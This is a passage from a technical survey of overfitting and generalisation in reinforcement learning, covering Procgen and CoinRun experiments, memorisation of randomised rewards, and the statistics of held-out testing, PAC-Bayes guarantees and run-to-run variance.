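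| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The best possible training average never increases in expectation as scenarios are added, so it cannot explain the rise in the agents' actual training average. Adding scenarios must therefore have reduced the optimisation error, which is the shortfall from that best average.

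Both OpenAI papers attribute this to an implicit curriculum. Some generated levels are much easier than others, and an agent that learns to avoid monsters on an easy level can use the skill on a hard one, where it would otherwise seldom get any reward. With 100 levels, an agent can score well by learning what works in each level separately, but most of that is useless elsewhere. With hundreds of thousands, it returns to each level too seldom for this to work, so it gains mainly from skills that work across levels, which also raise its score on the training levels. On this account, the low point at 1,600 levels occurs because there are too many levels to learn one by one but not yet enough variety to make general skills easy to learn.

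The account fits the numbers, but neither paper tests it directly, which could be done by removing the easy levels. The scores in the table also partly measure how quickly an agent learns, because they come from agents trained for two billion timesteps. On unlimited levels, CoinRun-Platforms agents kept improving until about six billion timesteps, when they scored about 20.

### Agents that learn random rewards

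An agent can score higher on its training levels than on test levels without having memorised the training levels, because it may have learned general rules that happen to suit them better. One way to test for memorisation is to assign rewards that follow no general rule, so that the agent can score well only by memorising.

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on grid mazes and tested them on new ones. Some objects in the mazes added points and others subtracted them, and the maximum score in every maze was 2.1. With ordinary rewards, the best agents reached this maximum in training whether they had 10 mazes or 10,000. On new mazes of the simplest type, convolutional agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mazes scored −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1, respectively.

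The researchers then reversed the value of each object in the training mazes with a probability of one half. The reversals depended on the maze's seed, so they were the same on every visit, but agents could no longer infer an object's value from its appearance. An agent could do well only by recognising the maze and recalling what each object in it was worth. With 1,000 of these mazes, agents still scored 2.0 in training, which means they had memorised the mazes almost perfectly. With 10,000, they scored 1.2 and a larger network scored 1.6, so they had memorised a good part of that set too. On new mazes with ordinary rewards, all these agents scored about zero or below.

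*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar test on simulated physical tasks, where the limit was much lower. The researchers divided the possible states of a task into three regions and, with a chosen probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1. Each seed had its own fixed multipliers. In Cartpole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the agent learned the random rewards of a single seed. With 100 seeds it could not, and it learned the true reward instead, as long as some of that reward remained. The result was the same for a simulated throwing arm. Cartpole is an easy test, though, because almost any policy that keeps the pole up to collect random positive rewards will also do well under the original rewards.

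In the paper's other experiments, which used the true rewards, the number of seeds needed again depended on the task. About ten were enough for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent swings upwards, and five for the throwing arm with one target box. When the researchers added four decoy boxes and told the agent which of the five was correct, 100 seeds were too few. In a task where the agent uncovers a hidden image bit by bit and guesses what it shows, a gap remained even with 10,000 training images. With a bigger network, an agent could also memorise random labels for 10,000 handwritten digits. Images probably make memorising easier because they contain so much detail that distinguishes one scenario from another.

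A network that can memorise can still generalise when there is something general to learn. Zhang and colleagues compared a large convolutional network with a fully connected one, which has separate weights for every position in the maze. The convolutional network was at least as good at memorising random rewards, but after training on 1,000 ordinary mazes it scored 2.0 on new ones, while the fully connected network scored 1.6. Convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, which suits a maze where an object has the same value wherever it lies. This advantage disappeared with random rewards, which tied an object's value to the particular maze.

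### How repeated levels change what an agent experiences

Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why ordinary training can favour memorising even when general rules exist. They model a training level as a fixed function from a sequence of actions to everything that follows. If an agent repeats the same moves in the same level, it gets the same result, including anything that would have been a matter of chance in a new level. For an agent that trains on a finite set of levels $I$, the probability of an event after action $a$ is

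$$P_I(\text{event} \mid h, a) = \sum_{i \in I} P(i \mid h)\ \mathbf{1}[\text{the event follows in level } i]$$

where $h$ is the history of the episode so far, and $P(i \mid h)$ is the probability that the agent is in level $i$ given that history. The last factor is 1 if the event follows in level $i$ and 0 if it does not. As the episode goes on, the history rules out more and more levels. Once only one is left, the agent can predict the future with certainty. In the game itself, the future depends on the current state and on chance, and no amount of history removes the chance.

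Suppose that each level contains a jump with a hidden landing place, and that half of all levels have spikes there. An agent that jumps straight away gets a return of 1 if the landing is clear and 0 if it is not. An agent that stops to look always gets 0.8, because looking takes time. In a new level, looking is better, since jumping returns only 0.5 on average. But an agent that recognises its training levels can jump where the landing is clear and look where it is not.

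| Policy | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Always look | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recognise the level, then choose | 0.90 | 0.65 |

For the second row, we assume that half of the training levels have spikes and that the agent treats each new level as a random training level. The agent then jumps half the time, so its average is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.65$.

Bertran and colleagues prove in general that, on the training levels, the best policy that uses the level's identity does at least as well as the best policy that uses only an estimate of the game's current state. Under the true measure, the second policy does at least as well as the first. They compare the level-specific policy to a speed-run, in which a human player who knows every hazard in advance races through a level without the caution a newcomer would need. They also show that, averaged over all possible draws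 of training levels, the repeated levels have the same dynamics as the game. The overfitting therefore comes from reusing one finite set of levels, and it shrinks as the set grows.

They adapt a bound from supervised learning to say how quickly. If returns lie in a range of width $C$ and the agent trains on $n$ levels, the expected generalisation gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{n} \times \mathrm{MI}}$$

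where MI, the mutual information, measures how much one could learn about the choice of training levels by inspecting the trained policy. The bound is zero for a policy that would have been the same whatever the training levels. More levels help only if the policy does not absorb correspondingly more information about them, and a policy that stores every level does just that.

The results of an experiment on CoinRun were consistent with the analysis. With 500 training levels and a network with memory, an agent scored 9.74 out of 10 on training levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on unlimited levels scored 9.14 and 9.05, respectively. On training levels that it solved, the 500-level agent reached the coin almost five frames sooner on average than the unlimited-level agent, in episodes of 45 to 50 frames. On new levels, it was only about one and a half frames faster. The times varied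 widely, but one would expect this pattern from an agent that moves faster through levels it knows.

An agent can recognise a level by its appearance, such as a background that occurs in no other training level. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies agents that rely on parts of the image unrelated to how the task works. Even without such clues, an agent can identify a level by the events of the game, for example if it is the only training level with two enemies before the first platform. The agent can use memory to work out which level it is in, but a designer cannot remove that memory if the agent also needs it to work out what is off the screen.

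Bertran and colleagues tried to make recognition less useful instead. They split the training levels into groups, trained a separate policy for each group on top of shared layers, and used the average of these policies to choose moves during training. A risky jump that works in only one group then tends not to be chosen. The test score rose to 8.23, still below the 9.05 of the agent trained on unlimited levels.

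Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how much information the internal features of Procgen agents carry about which training level is on the screen. Algorithms such as PPO train an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts future return, and the two often share most of a network. Recognising the level helps the critic because future return depends on what lies ahead in that level, whereas the right move more often depends only on what is nearby. When the actor and critic had separate networks, information about level identity was 20% lower in the actor and 35% higher in the critic than in the shared network. The separated agents also scored better on both training and new levels, even against a shared network with four times as many parameters. Learning to predict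 return may therefore cause part of an agent's tendency to memorise levels.

Garcin and colleagues do not always treat it as overfitting when an agent's choices contain information about which level it is in. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line, and some levels contain more defective parts than others. Even a perfect inspector would reject more parts in those levels, so its choices would give some information about the level.

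### Why added randomness is not a reliable check

Before held-out levels became common, researchers often used randomness to guard against memorising. Sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous move, had shown that the Brute was memorising moves in Atari games. Zhang and colleagues tested whether randomness also works on neural networks. They repeated the previous move a quarter of the time, started the agent at random places in the maze, or did both.

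Adding random starts during training improved scores on new mazes only slightly, and sticky actions gave similar results. Agents could still fit randomly rewarded mazes almost perfectly. Adding the randomness only in testing also failed to detect overfitting. Agents that did badly on new mazes still scored highly on their training mazes with the randomness added. An agent trained on 10 mazes and one trained on 10,000 scored nearly the same on their training mazes at every level of stickiness, although their scores on new mazes were far apart.

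The Brute replays stored moves whatever is on the screen, so after a single repeated move, the rest of its sequence no longer matches the state of the game. A neural network receives the screen as input at every step. If a repeated move carries the agent one square too far, the walls and objects are still where they were in training, so the agent can recognise the level, correct its path and walk to the object it has learned to seek.

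Randomness did help in CoinRun. With 500 training levels, the OpenAI researchers replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones or, in separate runs, gave the agent a larger bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. Either change improved scores on new levels more than the methods they borrowed from supervised learning, which included penalties on large weights and random masks over parts of the image. A badly timed jump in CoinRun can be fatal, whereas a wrong step in a maze usually wastes only a little time, so random moves may have made finely timed, level-specific routes too risky in CoinRun but not in the mazes. The researchers expected the benefit to vary greatly between games, so an experimenter has to check whether added randomness has helped by testing the agent on levels it has not seen.

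### The size of the gap in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Procgen, usually with 200 easy training levels and 25 million timesteps. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score on new levels of 0.40 for its method, against 0.33 for the original PPO results. On this scale, 1 is roughly the highest possible score in each game and 0 is roughly the score of an agent that cannot see the screen. New levels are clearly still difficult under the standard protocol, but the scores alone do not show how much of the difficulty is overfitting, because an agent may also have failed to learn its training levels.

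*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) gives scores on both sets of levels for eight of the games. The agents trained with PPO on 200 levels, for only 8 million timesteps because computing power was limited. On the same scale, they averaged 0.25 on training levels and 0.19 on new ones, a drop of about a quarter. Keshari also measured the scores of an agent that presses buttons at random. The table shows five of the games, in each game's own points, with a longer run for Heist.

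| Game | Random play, new levels | Trained agent, training levels | Trained agent, new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 24.11 | 22.89 | 1.22 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| Heist, 25 million timesteps | 3.15 | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

The CoinRun agents earned little more than half of the ten points available even on their training levels, so they had not trained for long enough to memorise those levels. Their gap of almost zero therefore doesn't show that overfitting has gone away. In StarPilot, the gap grew from −0.23 to 2.11 in longer runs of 25 million timesteps. Those runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra training may not be the only cause.

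Heist, in which the agent must collect keys and open locks to reach a gem, shows the most extreme overfitting. The agent scores 10 points for finishing a level and 0 otherwise. After 25 million timesteps of training on 200 levels, the agents finished about 69% of those levels but only 30% of new ones, compared with 32% for random play. Training therefore had no measurable benefit on new levels. Chen and colleagues also list Heist among the games that remain difficult for their method.

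The size of a gap also depends on how the tester turns a policy into moves. A PPO policy assigns a probability to each possible move, and the tester can either sample a move from those probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Miner, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on new levels with sampled moves and 0.60 with the most likely move, which is worse than random play. Yet the gap was 1.55 with sampled moves and only 0.61 with the most likely move, because agents playing the second way fail on nearly everything. A gap therefore means little unless the tester states the rule and reports the score for random play.

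Changing the network can improve generalisation without extra training levels. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) compared the usual IMPALA-CNN with a version that averages each of its final feature maps into a single number, which discards most of the information about where things are on the screen. On the easy training levels of all 16 games, the two networks scored almost the same, but the new one did better on unseen levels. The largest version of the new network had 35% fewer parameters than the standard network and scored 17% higher on unseen levels.

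The improvement was greatest in games where the character moves around a fixed screen. When Trumpp and colleagues shifted the characters and objects in the image, the standard network's choice of moves changed much more than the new network's, which suggests that the standard network had relied on exact positions. In CoinRun and Ninja, where the view follows the character, positions on the screen are more informative, and the standard network had an advantage early in training. On the hard versions of these games, which use 1,000 training levels and 100 million timesteps, the standard network's score on new levels stopped improving early and the new network overtook it.

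## What a held-out score estimates, and how precisely

The new-level scores in the Procgen experiments come from a sample of levels. Readers take them as evidence about every level the game could generate, an inference that requires five premises.

1. The policy can act in the test scenarios: it can process what it observes there, and its actions work there.
2. The experimenter draws the test scenarios independently from the true measure.
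3. Nobody has used those scenarios to train, tune or choose the policy.
4. The return measures what the designer wants.
5. There are enough test scenarios to make large chance errors unlikely.

If all five hold, the policy's average return on the test scenarios is probably close to its average over all the scenarios that matter. Statistics can help decide how many scenarios to test, but not which return to use. A cleaning robot that earns reward whenever its camera shows no dirt could score perfectly by facing a wall, and a larger test would only measure that score more precisely.

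### Why the held-out average is unbiased

Suppose the experimenter fixes a policy $\hat{\pi}$, draws $m$ test scenarios and runs one episode in each. If $X_j$ is the return in scenario $j$, the held-out average is

$$H_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} X_j$$

The policy did not depend on the test scenarios, so knowing the policy gives no information about which ones will come up. Each is still a random draw from the true measure $\mu$, and the expected value of each $X_j$ is the policy's true average $J(\hat{\pi})$. Therefore

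$$\mathbb{E}\big[H_m \mid \hat{\pi}\big] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\big[R_\theta(\hat{\pi})\big] = J(\hat{\pi})$$

This holds for any training algorithm and any size of network, even if the policy has badly overfitted. The lookup table from the maze example has a true average of 0.325, and repeated tests on random draws from all 1,000 mazes will average 0.325 too.

The calculation fails for the training average because the policy depends on the training scenarios. The lookup table stores the 100 training mazes, so given the table, those mazes are not a random draw from the 1,000, and the table always scores 1.00 on them.

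Strictly, the test draw must be able to include training mazes. Excluding them makes hardly any difference in a game with billions of seeds and 200 training levels.

### How far off a single test can be

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one test. For independent scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an error of size $\varepsilon$ or more occurs:

$$P\big(|H_m - J(\hat{\pi})| \ge \varepsilon\big) \ \le\ 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

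Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the risk of a larger error that the tester will accept, gives the margin

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(2/\delta)$ is about 3.69.

| Test scenarios | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.30 |
| 100 | ±0.14 |
| 1,000 | ±0.043 |
| 10,000 | ±0.014 |

If returns cover a range of width $C$ instead of 1, the margin is $C$ times as large. Each CoinRun score used 10,000 episodes. If every episode had its own new level, the margin for a single policy's success rate was 1.4 percentage points, far smaller than the 32.7-point gap found after training on 100 levels.

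Hoeffding's margin is the same for all policies, although scores vary much less when a policy nearly always succeeds. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, use a sharper inequality based on the relative entropy between two success rates:

$$\mathrm{kl}(p \,\|\, q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

With confidence $1-\delta$, the kl form of Chernoff's bound limits the true average $q$ to values satisfying $\mathrm{kl}(H_m \| q) \le \ln(2/\delta)/m$, where $H_m$ is the average score on $m$ held-out scenarios and $\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)$ is the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with means $p$ and $q$. By Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(p\|q) \ge 2(p-q)^2$, so this range always lies inside Hoeffding's. If a policy succeeds in 95 of 100 test scenarios, then at 95% confidence Hoeffding's inequality puts its true success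 rate at about 0.81 or more, and the kl bound puts it at about 0.87 or more.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting standard errors for tests of language models. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an unseen "super-population", which plays the role of the true measure. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{m}$, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. For 95 successes in 100, that gives about ±0.04. The interval is this narrow because it assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is a good approximation only in large samples. With 100 successes in 100, the estimated standard error is zero, but the true success rate need not be exactly 1, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

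All these margins are too small if the test scenarios come in related groups. DROP, a reading test for language models, asks several questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get all the questions about it wrong. On real results, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when accounting for the groups, compared with 0.44 otherwise. Mazes that share a floor plan would cause the same problem.

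Two policies are easier to compare if both face the same test scenarios, because an unusually hard draw lowers both scores. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 across scenarios, using the same scenarios for both halves the variance of the difference, as would doubling the number of scenarios drawn separately for each policy.

### More scenarios or more episodes

Repeated episodes in one scenario also form a related group. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the policy's expected return from one scenario to another, and let $\sigma^2$ be the average variance between episodes of the same scenario. For a test with $m$ scenarios and $k$ episodes in each, Milletarì and Kundu derive

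$$\mathrm{Var}(H) = \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mk}$$

More episodes per scenario reduce only the second term. The table shows four ways to allocate 4,000 episodes when $\tau$ is 0.2 and $\sigma$ is 0.4.

| Scenarios | Episodes in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 0.029 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.009 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.007 |

With 50 scenarios, even an unlimited number of episodes would leave a standard error of 0.028, because running more episodes on the same scenarios doesn't show how typical those scenarios are. An analyst who treated 4,000 episodes from the 50 scenarios as independent would report a standard error of about 0.007, four times too small.

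Milletarì and Kundu simulated the mistake of pooling repeated attempts at the same tasks. They used 20 tasks, whose success rates they drew evenly between 0 and 1, with 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 0.4825. Its standard error was 0.073 by the correct formula but 0.025 when they pooled all 400 attempts. As they added attempts, the pooled standard error kept falling, even though the test still covered only 20 tasks.

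Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, conclude from the same formula that a tester with a fixed number of episodes should use as many different tasks as possible. In their example, $\tau^2$ is five times $\sigma^2$, and 100 tasks with four trials each give a 68% lower standard error than ten tasks with 40 trials each. But for confidence intervals they recommend a formula that divides by the total number of trials, which repeats the pooling mistake of treating all trials as independent.

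One episode per scenario is not always the best choice, because a new scenario may cost far more than another episode. A robotics team might need an hour to rearrange a room and two minutes to run the robot in it. If a new scenario costs $c$ times as much as an episode, the variance for a given budget is lowest at about

$$k = \frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{c}$$

episodes in each. With the spreads above and $c = 30$, that is about 11.

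Extra episodes also help if the tester cares only about a fixed list of scenarios. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of 26 engineering tasks, ran the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on each. With the tasks held fixed, the 95% interval for its average score is 0.305 to 0.326. This interval accounts for chance differences between runs, but it is too narrow for a claim about engineering tasks in general.

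Language-model agents can vary a lot between attempts at the same task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared agent configurations on four tasks and found that 53.9% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating the same configuration. Detecting small improvements therefore takes many repetitions, even on a fixed list of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, in which detecting a gain of two percentage points took about nine runs of the whole set and detecting a gain of one point took about 36.

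### Guarantees from training scores alone

A designer with few scenarios may want to train on all of them and calculate a guarantee from the training scores. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to the trained policy's training average, because the policy depends on the scenarios. It does apply to any policy fixed in advance. If training can produce only $L$ different policies, the designer can ask for a margin that holds for all of them at once. The chance that at least one policy exceeds the margin is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so allowing each policy a risk of $\delta/L$ keeps the total risk at $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $L$ policies then satisfy

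$$\big|\hat{J}_n(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2L/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training scenarios. Training may then pick any of the policies for any reason, and the margin still holds. This is the bound from Wang and colleagues that gave the margins for the maze policies. It grows slowly with $L$, reaching only 0.19 for 50 policies and 100 scenarios.

Neural networks make $L$ enormous. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ forms, and the logarithm of that number is about 22 million. A margin of 0.1 would require about 1.1 billion training scenarios. With Procgen's 200 training levels, the formula gives a margin of about 235, a bound researchers call vacuous because it guarantees nothing. The bound is so loose because it has to cover every network the system could represent, including those that memorise their training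 levels.

PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", allow for the fact that some policies are more plausible than others. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied them to robots in new environments. The designer first chooses a prior $P_0$, a probability distribution over policies, without looking at the training environments. Training then produces a second distribution $P$, and the robot draws its policy at random from $P$. For scores between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

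$$J(P) \ \ge\ \hat{J}_n(P) - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $J(P)$ and $\hat{J}_n(P)$ are the true and training averages over policies drawn from $P$. The KL divergence, $\sum_\pi P(\pi)\ln\big(P(\pi)/P_0(\pi)\big)$, measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 50 policies. If training puts all the weight on one of them, the divergence is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9, which gives nearly the same bound as the finite-class one. If training instead spreads the weight evenly over 25 policies that work well, the divergence is only $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. A survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), finds the approach most valuable when there are very many possible policies but the good ones lie close together.

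In one simulation by Majumdar and colleagues, a wheeled robot had to cross a field of randomly placed cylinders using a depth sensor. They put a uniform prior on 50 simple steering rules and calculated the guarantee with the relative-entropy form of the bound, which is tighter than the square-root form above. To check the guarantee, they estimated the true success rate from 100,000 new environments.

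| Training environments | Guaranteed success rate (99% confidence) | Estimated true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

With so few policies, a guarantee from training scores can be about as strong as one from a held-out test. If the designer had tested one policy in 1,000 new environments and it had succeeded in 91.2% of them, the relative-entropy inequality would guarantee a success rate of about 88.0% at the same confidence, compared with 87.9% from the training scores.

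The comparison favours held-out testing when the policy is a neural network. Majumdar and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to pick up objects, using 2,000 objects for training. The guaranteed success rate was 70.6%, and the arm picked up 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. By the same inequality, that test alone guarantees about 78%. The task was also easier to certify than most, because training adjusted only the last three layers of a network that already processed images well. An identical network trained without the KL penalty succeeded with about 78.0% of new objects, so the penalty seems to have improved the policy as well as provided the guarantee.

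They also tested the method on a real drone. After training in 1,000 simulated environments, the guaranteed success rate was 88.6%, and the drone completed 18 of 20 flights around real obstacles. Twenty flights are too few to check the guarantee, since the exact 95% confidence interval for the real success rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The guarantee also formally covers only environments like the simulated ones.

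Large networks remain difficult because the shift in each weight adds to the KL divergence. If the prior is a bell curve for each weight, moving the centre of one curve by one standard deviation adds 0.5. Moving a million weights this way adds 500,000, which is far too much for a sample of 2,000 scenarios to offset. Later robotics research has therefore looked for priors close to a good policy. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020) learned one from demonstrations, and *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) used generative models, which produce artificial examples. The designer can also set aside some of the real scenarios to build the prior, but that leaves fewer for calculating the bound, much as with a held-out set.

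Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, calculate useful PAC-Bayes bounds for simulated walking robots during training. They judge earlier bounds of this kind for reinforcement learning to be vacuous. Their bound covers only new episodes in the same environment, so a policy with an excellent bound could still fail in a new scenario. Tasdighi and colleagues get tight bounds for similar robots, but they first freeze the policy and run 100 fresh episodes, so their method is a form of held-out testing.

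*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the first useful bounds for language models, obtained by compressing the models so strongly that far fewer distinct ones were possible. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) extends such bounds to a model with 70 billion parameters. These bounds apply to how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but an agent that predicts text well may still fail at a task with many steps.

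### What the average hides

Suppose a delivery robot scores 0.95 in almost every scenario but drives into a canal and scores 0 in one scenario out of 1,000. These accidents lower its true average by less than 0.001, too little for an ordinary test to detect. A test with 100 scenarios has a 90% chance of containing no such accident, and even one with 1,000 has a 37% chance.

The designer could penalize accidents more heavily, for instance by scoring them −100. The true average would then fall by about 0.1, but most tests with 100 scenarios would still include no accident and so overestimate the average. Because scores would range from −100 to 1, Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 scenarios would grow from 0.014 to about 1.4.

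Reporting the accident rate separately is usually clearer. The accident rate is also an average, of scores that are 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, so the same methods apply. If a policy has no accidents in $m$ independent test scenarios, the highest accident rate $p$ consistent with that result at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-p)^m = 0.05$, so $p$ is about $3/m$. One hundred accident-free scenarios rule out rates above about 3%. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 accident-free scenarios.

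An average score also doesn't show whether an agent succeeds unreliably in every scenario or reliably in only some. An agent that succeeds half the time in every scenario has the same average as one that always succeeds in half the scenarios and never in the rest. In a randomly chosen scenario, the first agent has a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row, while the second has a 50% chance. Researchers use pass^k to mean the probability that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, and Milletarì and Kundu derive formulas for the uncertainty of its estimates.

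A higher average can hide losses on individual tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 104 banking-support tasks from 47.9% to 62.4%. The success rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28. Some of these changes are probably noise, since only 46 of the 97 were statistically significant on their own, but a bank that relied on one of the 28 tasks would want to know about the drop.

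### Judging a policy and judging a training method

The margins so far apply to a single trained policy. Rerunning the same training program with a new random seed gives a different policy, which may be much better or worse. A company about to release one policy needs to test only that policy. But if it trains ten and releases the one with the best test score, that score is likely to be too high, because the company used the test scenarios to choose. A researcher who claims that one training method beats another needs to know how each method's policies perform on average and how much they vary from run to run.

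Let $\omega$ be the standard deviation of $J(\hat{\pi})$ between training runs. If the researcher trains $r$ policies independently and tests each in one episode of $m$ fresh scenarios of its own, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\omega^2}{r} + \frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2}{rm}$$

With $\omega = 0.1$, five runs and 4,000 test scenarios for each policy, the standard error is 0.045. Almost all of it comes from the first term, so more test scenarios would barely reduce it, whereas 20 runs would halve it. A researcher who tests only one policy cannot estimate $\omega$, however many test scenarios they use.

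Patterson and colleagues show that an average over a few runs can be misleading. They trained deep Q-networks on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, and about 5% of the runs ended very badly. A sample of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including none of these failures. In one such sample, the average was too high, and several standard confidence intervals failed to contain the true mean. About 30 runs were enough to estimate the mean accurately. Some researchers drop the best and worst quarters of their runs before averaging, which gives steadier results but can remove these failures.

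Patterson and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of interval that look alike on a graph. A confidence interval shows how precisely the mean is known, and it shrinks towards zero width as the number of runs grows. A tolerance interval covers a chosen share of runs, such as 90%, with a stated confidence, and it stays wide if results differ widely between runs. The tolerance interval is more informative for someone who can train only once.

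The runs also have to vary everything that would vary in use. If they all train on the same 200 levels, the spread in their scores reflects the effect of the random seed but not the effect of which levels were chosen. The CoinRun study avoided this problem by using new training levels for each of its five repetitions.

Tuning raises the same issue. Researchers commonly try many settings, keep the best, and repeat only the final training with new seeds. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, object that the resulting intervals don't account for luck in the search for settings. In their extreme example, which resembles the stored Mountain Car policy, an algorithm treats every policy parameter as a setting, so all learning happens during tuning. They propose that an algorithm should include its own rule for choosing settings,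 so that each repetition starts from scratch and the spread of results includes the effect of that choice.

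## Shared observation and action spaces

An experimenter can score a policy only in scenarios where the policy can run. A policy is a function from one type of observation to one type of action, so every scenario must use those types. If a scenario supplies a different type of observation or requires an action the policy cannot choose, the policy has no return there and the held-out average is undefined. Kirk and colleagues' definition of a contextual Markov decision process meets part of this requirement because it fixes the set of actions.

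### Inputs and outputs that fit

Procgen's designers gave all 16 games the same interface so that one training program would work for each. At every step, the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and chooses one of 15 actions. Some games need fewer than 15, and the extra actions do nothing, according to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A network trained on Heist will therefore run on StarPilot and produce a score without any change to its code.

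Melting Pot, a set of games for groups of agents, has no such guarantee. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, call the physical part of each game (the map, the objects and the rules) its substrate, and define a policy on a substrate as

$$\pi : \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{A} \times \dots \times \mathcal{X} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A})$$

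Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of observations, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions and $\Delta(\mathcal{A})$ is the set of probability distributions over actions. The policy's input is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and its output is a probability for each possible next action. They state that "Policies are not transferable between substrates", because $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ can differ between these games. Their test scenarios keep the substrate an agent trained in and change the other players.

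A mismatch between the training and test spaces can make a test impossible to run. *Breaking the Grid* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained agents to steer through mazes with a very large set of actions, then changed that set without retraining the agents. Some of the trained networks failed to load with the changed set, so the results show dashes instead of scores. One method kept most of its performance when the researchers added two actuators, the components that move the agent, to a regularly structured maze. With four or more extra actuators, every method failed.

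A designer can relax the requirement of a fixed action set by giving the policy a description of each action. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system that learns a representation of each action from observations of that action, then feeds these representations to the policy. The policy can then choose among actions it never had in training.

### Swapping the left and right buttons

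Matching types guarantee a score, but the score may still be a poor measure of the skill the experimenter is interested in. Two scenarios have the same format if their observations and actions have the same types. They have the same meaning if a given observation indicates the same situation in both and a given action has the same effect. Their content overlaps if they share objects, rules or sub-tasks, so that what an agent learned in one can help in the other. The table applies these conditions to an agent trained on Procgen's Maze, in which a mouse moves up, down, left or right to find cheese.

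| Test | Same format | Same meaning | Overlapping content |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Maze levels | yes | yes | yes |
| Maze with left and right swapped | yes | no | yes |
| CaveFlyer | yes | no | partly |
| WebShop | no | – | – |

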